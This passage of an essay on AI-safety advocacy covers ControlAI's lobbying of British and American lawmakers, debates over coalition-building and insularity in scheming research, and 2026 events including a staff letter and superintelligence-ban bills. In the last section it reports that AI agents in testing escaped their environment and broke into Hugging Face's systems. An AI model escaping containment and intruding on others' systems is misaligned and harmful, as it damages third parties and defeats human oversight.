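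The fullest account of the results is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they recommend giving ControlAI more money. They report that about three staff members started with no contacts in December 2024 and had 125 signatures by May 2026, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures. Nearly half of the politicians the staff met who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. ControlAI lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, among the signatories.

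lgonza and the co-author rank this among the fastest of nine British campaigns they compared. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, needed five and a half years to win over 246 parliamentarians. But only about 46 of ControlAI's signatories were in the House of Commons, while the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent about 10,000 emails, which produced perhaps five to ten signatures.

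The campaign has led to two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026 a group of MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. That September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. ControlAI clearly influenced both texts by Haas's test of who drafted what, but neither yet binds a company. The 125 did not sign up to a ban either. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* explains that the group began pressing for prohibition as its conversations with them went on.

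ControlAI has also worked abroad. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers in all and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), by its founder, Andrea Miotti. In Canada its briefings led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. It also pays video makers to reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million.

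The number of politicians who signed after a single meeting supports Alfour's view that many had simply not heard the argument. However, those who agreed to meet may have been unusually open to it, and they risked little by signing. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, offers a different explanation. He said after an international summit in Delhi that officials in many countries had heard about very powerful AI and dismissed it as an American idea. ControlAI has also had much less access to ministers than the industry has. British records for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025 show at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI.

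### Political will and research

*The current bottleneck is political will*, by CeSIA's director, argues more broadly that AI companies have not adopted many of the safety measures researchers have already worked out, so more research will achieve little until governments enforce those measures. Yet American AI governance groups employ about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, according to an estimate by the Center for AI Policy, which was itself an advocacy group.

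The essay also accuses advocates of hiding what they believe. About ten organizations wrote a joint submission to an international consultation without naming any specific risk, because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA refused to sign. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, about 7% raised something like loss of control, but fewer than 1% mentioned extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

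Ball objects that governments may lock in bad rules by acting early. Another objection is that experts who campaign may lose the reputation for neutrality that gets them invited to meetings. CeSIA's director takes this seriously, having benefited from such invitations, but replies that some organizations can campaign while others stay neutral, as they do in older fields.

The essay is less convincing about what happens after officials are persuaded. It cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective persuasion methods known, changed attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and therefore recommends repeated contact with the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs matter most. This strategy still relies on experts, and a minister who believes them may give way to industry anyway if no voters or organizations will defend the policy.

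### Allies with other worries

McCoy would look for those defenders among people AI already affects, such as graduates who cannot find work and women humiliated by sexual deepfakes, because they will fight hardest. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains AI risk to the public, also wants to include parents and opponents of data centres. Voters rank extinction last among their worries about AI, so it may reach the agenda only alongside the others.

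Leicht replies that the coalition's other causes would displace extinction risk from any law it won. The Sentinel dispute supports both sides, since residents gave the physicists political weight but mostly wanted the missiles moved. Opposition to data centres could follow the same pattern. According to tracking cited in Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, communities passed about 33 of roughly 45 local measures on data centres in November 2026, mostly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Cheaper power might satisfy many of those voters without making any AI model safer.

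The two sides are closer than they sound, because Leicht and McCoy both want allies with specific grievances and disagree mainly about whether to gather them into one movement. Leicht recommends narrow groups that genuinely represent artists, workers or young people, and he praises Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

### The charge of insularity

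Outsiders may also hesitate to join a network they don't trust. Transformer describes researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who share funders, homes and social lives with one another and with employees of the companies they study. It cites a paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape language studies of fifty years ago. Researchers in those studies hoped to find language and read too much into the animals' signs. Many of the scheming papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected such behaviour. Transformer had little reason to exaggerate these faults, because it shares its main funder with the network.

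Researchers reply that the usual checks are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the models have changed. Peer review in computer science also works badly because some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews.

This justifies publishing early, but it does not explain why so few outsiders check the work. A group could publish a result immediately and still pay sceptics to repeat the experiment. Secrecy inside companies is harder to fix. One former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching drafts for anything unflattering, and said this affected which projects people were willing to start.

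### The incidents and warnings of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At first the news attracted less attention than campaigners expected. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who works with ControlAI, said she was amazed how far she had to scroll to find it, as Kamal Ahmed (2026) reports in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

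On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and Willison later counted 1,324, slightly more than the estimated full-time workforce of the AI safety field in 2025. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

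Congress responded more strongly in early September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned in a widely shared thread that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, said in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* that "this is the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher." He was probably exaggerating, since RAND's experts had warned Congress in 2023 and ControlAI had briefed dozens of offices. But Congress reacted to a resignation and a real break-in as it had not to years of briefings.

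On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to the first step. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed that development should slow, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Two days later President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation.

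Later that month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Their bills were still in committee after the November elections. Cross's doubts about crises seem justified here, because the July break-in led politicians to listen to experts, but Congress had still not followed their advice.

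### Whether company staff are an independent constituency

AI company employees could be the constituency the AI safety network lacks. They understand the technology, and their employers cannot easily replace them. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract after its staff protested.

The Google employees opposed their employer, whereas Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the 2026 letter themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Many of the employees no doubt meant what they signed. But they risked little by signing while their employers agreed, so the letter cannot show how many would speak up if those companies changed their position.

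Companies can make it hard for employees to speak up. The Hill reported in 2024 that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had written that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns publicly. Six of them signed anonymously. California's SB 53 now protects some whistleblowers, but an employee who reports a danger inside a company is not necessarily free to campaign for a law the company opposes.

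Support for the Sanders–Casar bill is better evidence of independence than support for the letter, because the bill goes much further. Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a Google DeepMind engineer who said he was not speaking for his employer.
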